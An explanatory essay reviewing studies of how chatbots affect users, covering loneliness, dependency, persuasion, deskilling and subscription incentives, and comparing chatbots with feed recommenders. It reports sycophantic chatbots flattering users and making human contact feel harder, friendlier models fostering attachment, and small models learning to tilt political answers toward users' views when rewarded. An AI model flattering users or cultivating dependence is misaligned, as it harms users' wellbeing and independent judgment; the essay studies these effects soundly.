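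In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks. The users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and grew less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between chatbot styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. If a chatbot makes friends seem like harder work by comparison, it can gain users without improving.

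### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a randomised trial and an analysis of how people use ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the trial, in which researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

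On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. There was no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The differences between the groups were small. Voice users ended 0.03–0.04 points less lonely than text users on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.05 standard deviations.

Even this small advantage is hard to interpret, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people spent with the chatbot. People talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and to the text version for 4.4. If the voice leads people to talk for longer, and longer conversations do harm, the adjustment hides that harm.

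The trial's best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they started. But nobody was assigned to use it more, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup.

For the usage analysis in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Heavy users of the voice feature were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not.

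The two studies show why usage data can mislead. On the platform, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text conversations were more emotional. The studies counted cues somewhat differently, but the most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice, not that voice makes conversations emotional.

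### Wanting more and liking less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how friendly a chatbot was towards its user. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponded to warmth, humour and talk about itself. They made five versions, from cold to very friendly, by adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

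In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would overestimate the later benefit of friendliness nearly threefold.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Users of the friendly versions were sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points) and more interested in seeking AI companionship in future (by 5.8 points, confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). Since Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, this is direct evidence that the friendly versions shifted people's preferences, at least their stated ones. It isn't yet a feedback loop, because nobody retrained the model on these users' reactions. But a company that picked the version people returned to most could end up selecting for attachment.

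The chatbot's appeal and users' attachment to it both peaked at moderate friendliness. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level.

They also report that 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. This is less alarming than it sounds, because about 25% would have shown that pattern if wanting and liking had both drifted at random. The comparison between chatbot versions is more informative, and it suggests that friendly chatbots led about one extra person in 23 to show the pattern.

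After a month, the friendly and cold versions of the chatbot had the same effect on emotional health, to within about 0.05 SD. People who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who had debated policy (by 0.06 SD), perhaps because the debates helped.

Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to any of this, although it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, found something similar. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that had a summary of their past conversations, a profile from a questionnaire, or no personal information. People came to feel closer to the chatbot and find it more useful mostly because they used it repeatedly, though personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.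 Memory is the part of a chatbot most like a recommender, so these results weaken the comparison between the two, but a few weeks of summaries are a poor test of what years of saved conversations would do.

### Loneliness

Studies of whether chatbots relieve loneliness disagree, partly because they measure different things over different periods.

- Experiments by Julian De Freitas and others found that AI companions reduced momentary loneliness over a day and a week, as Stanford Social Innovation Review reported.
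- In a two-week trial with 296 new university students, texting a randomly chosen fellow student reduced loneliness, but a supportive chatbot did no better than writing a one-sentence diary entry (UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026)).
- In a 21-day trial with 183 people, a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness compared with word games, which turned out to be more habit-forming (*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026)).
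- Severely lonely Chinese students who used the companion app Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months, according to Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*.

A conversation can lift someone's mood for an evening without making them less lonely a month later, and very lonely people may benefit more. The two null results are also weak evidence of no effect, because with about 90–100 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or larger, several times the effect of leaving Facebook.

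Chatbot use looks more harmful in surveys that follow people for longer. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Those still heavily engaged a year later spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing.

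Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But they measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, so people could instead have turned to the app because they had lost touch with friends. Early use had no direct link to later wellbeing once they accounted for later use. The indirect links were tiny, at 0.02–0.03 SD of wellbeing for each SD of early use.

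### What Gallup's survey can't show

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people who use AI companions must have human friends too.

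The link with loneliness could arise because lonely people are more likely to try AI companions, even if the companions have no effect. If 20% of young people were lonely, and half of them had tried an AI companion, compared with 29% of everyone else, about 33% of all young people would have used one, as in the survey. Of those users, 30% would be lonely, compared with 15% of non-users.

AI companions could also make people lonelier, or something else could cause both loneliness and companion use. For example, having no trusted adult outside the family might lead people to confide in a chatbot, and Gallup found that it was strongly associated with having no friendships of any kind. Gallup's researchers acknowledge that a single survey can't separate these explanations. People who have used AI as a companion also don't necessarily depend on it. Among the British adults in Kirk and colleagues'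 trial, 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

### Political persuasion

A feed influences politics by choosing whose posts people see, whereas a chatbot can argue with them directly. A 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, summarised by Akbulut and colleagues, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive on political issues. Tailoring arguments to someone's demographics or existing opinions had only a small effect. The size of the model, its later training and the rhetorical strategy it was told to use mattered more.

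Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages matched to people's personality or ideology were more persuasive than generic ones. Both results can be right, since tailoring may help a little while other choices help more. If so, the main political risk from chatbots differs from the one Russell described, because a company or campaign could make a chatbot persuasive to everyone through its training and instructions, without learning anything about individual users.

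People may also like a chatbot's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), about 570 participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. The experiment didn't test deliberate persuasion, because the AI was instructed to advise on the decision and stay on topic.

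It is less clear whether a chatbot's political answers drift towards a user's views. Williams and colleagues' small chatbots learned to do this when simulated users rewarded it, but that isn't evidence about commercial products. Researchers could ask a commercial chatbot the same questions from accounts with long left-wing and right-wing histories and see whether the answers differ. To find out whether such answers harden opinions, they would have to randomly switch memory on or off for real users and survey those users over several months.

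### Skill and sameness at work

People who rely on a chatbot may lose skills, and people who all use the same one may produce similar work. In a survey of nearly 3,000 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France, most said AI tools helped them understand things more deeply, but a substantial share felt less creative when using them (Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry*). These self-reports don't show whether the teenagers actually were less creative, and findings about schoolwork may not apply to jobs.

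An employer could measure lost skill by giving a random half of its trainees a chatbot for six months, then having everyone do the same tasks without it. The loss would matter most where people need the skill to catch the chatbot's mistakes. Akbulut and colleagues devised a small test of whether people rely on an AI without catching its mistakes. They asked people for new uses for a household object, led them to believe that part of a bonus depended on the ideas being plausible, and counted how many of an AI's impossible suggestions they accepted.

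Sameness needs a different test, because it is visible only when the work of several people is compared. Suppose ten designers each produce a better poster with a chatbot's help, but eight of the posters use the same layout. An employer who judges them one at a time will see only the improvement. This resembles the diversity paradox in recommendations.

### Subscriptions, advertising and generated video

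A feed funded by advertising earns more the longer people scroll. A chatbot funded by subscriptions earns nothing extra from longer use, and each additional message uses computing power, but the company still benefits if people find the chatbot hard to leave.

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $3 a month to serve, and 10% of subscribers leave each month. The average subscriber stays ten months and brings in $170 after serving costs. A more habit-forming version costs $4 a month to serve, but only 5% leave each month, so the average stay is 20 months and the total rises to $320. A version that was simply more useful could produce the same figures, so, as with feeds, a company can't tell from retention whether it is helping people or trapping them.

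Advertising would add a direct reward for longer conversations. It could also do more harm in a chatbot than in a feed, because users may mistake paid advice for impartial advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreeable replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective.

Makers of companion apps have the strongest reason to encourage attachment, because they sell companionship. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with general ones such as ChatGPT. The difference may only reflect what each is for, since a good answer from a general chatbot can end the conversation.

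These incentives also apply to feeds of generated video. Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora app, both launched in September 2025, offered scrolling feeds of short AI-generated videos. When users make the videos with prompts and software ranks them, the feed is an ordinary recommender whose content is much cheaper to produce, as with AI-generated music. A system that generated each video for a particular viewer could go further by creating whatever it predicted that person would keep watching. Trials of chatbots can't show how either kind of feed affects wellbeing, because watching videos differs from having a conversation.

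### How far the likeness goes

Kirk and colleagues compare chatbots to social media recommenders because developers train both on short-term reactions that can conflict with long-term wellbeing. Both also compete for people's time.

But people often open a chatbot to get something done. In Gallup's survey, 82% had used AI to look up information, and a wrong answer may cause a problem that the user notices. Feeds offer fewer such checks. Chatbot conversations are also private, so nobody else competes for the user's attention and no crowd rewards outrage. But nobody else can object to bad advice either, and outsiders can't audit it as they can a feed.

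A chatbot can also give reasons, but they help only if the user can judge them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly, so users pay some attention to the reasoning. However, the sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' research often sounded neutral and academic, and people did not notice that they were one-sided.

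A company could test whether the recommender pattern has recurred with chatbots by randomly assigning new users to three groups for a year. One group would use a chatbot that adapts to them through memory, another would use the same chatbot without memory, and the third would have a limit on personal conversations. Detecting a wellbeing difference of 0.06 standard deviations, the size of the effect of deactivating Facebook, would take about 4,400 people in each group.

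If people using the adaptive chatbot became lonelier or more politically extreme than people using the one without memory, and the adaptive chatbot's replies moved in the same direction, the harm would be coming from adaptation to the user. If these two groups fared equally badly compared with the third group, the cause would more likely be the conversations themselves, and turning off memory wouldn't help.
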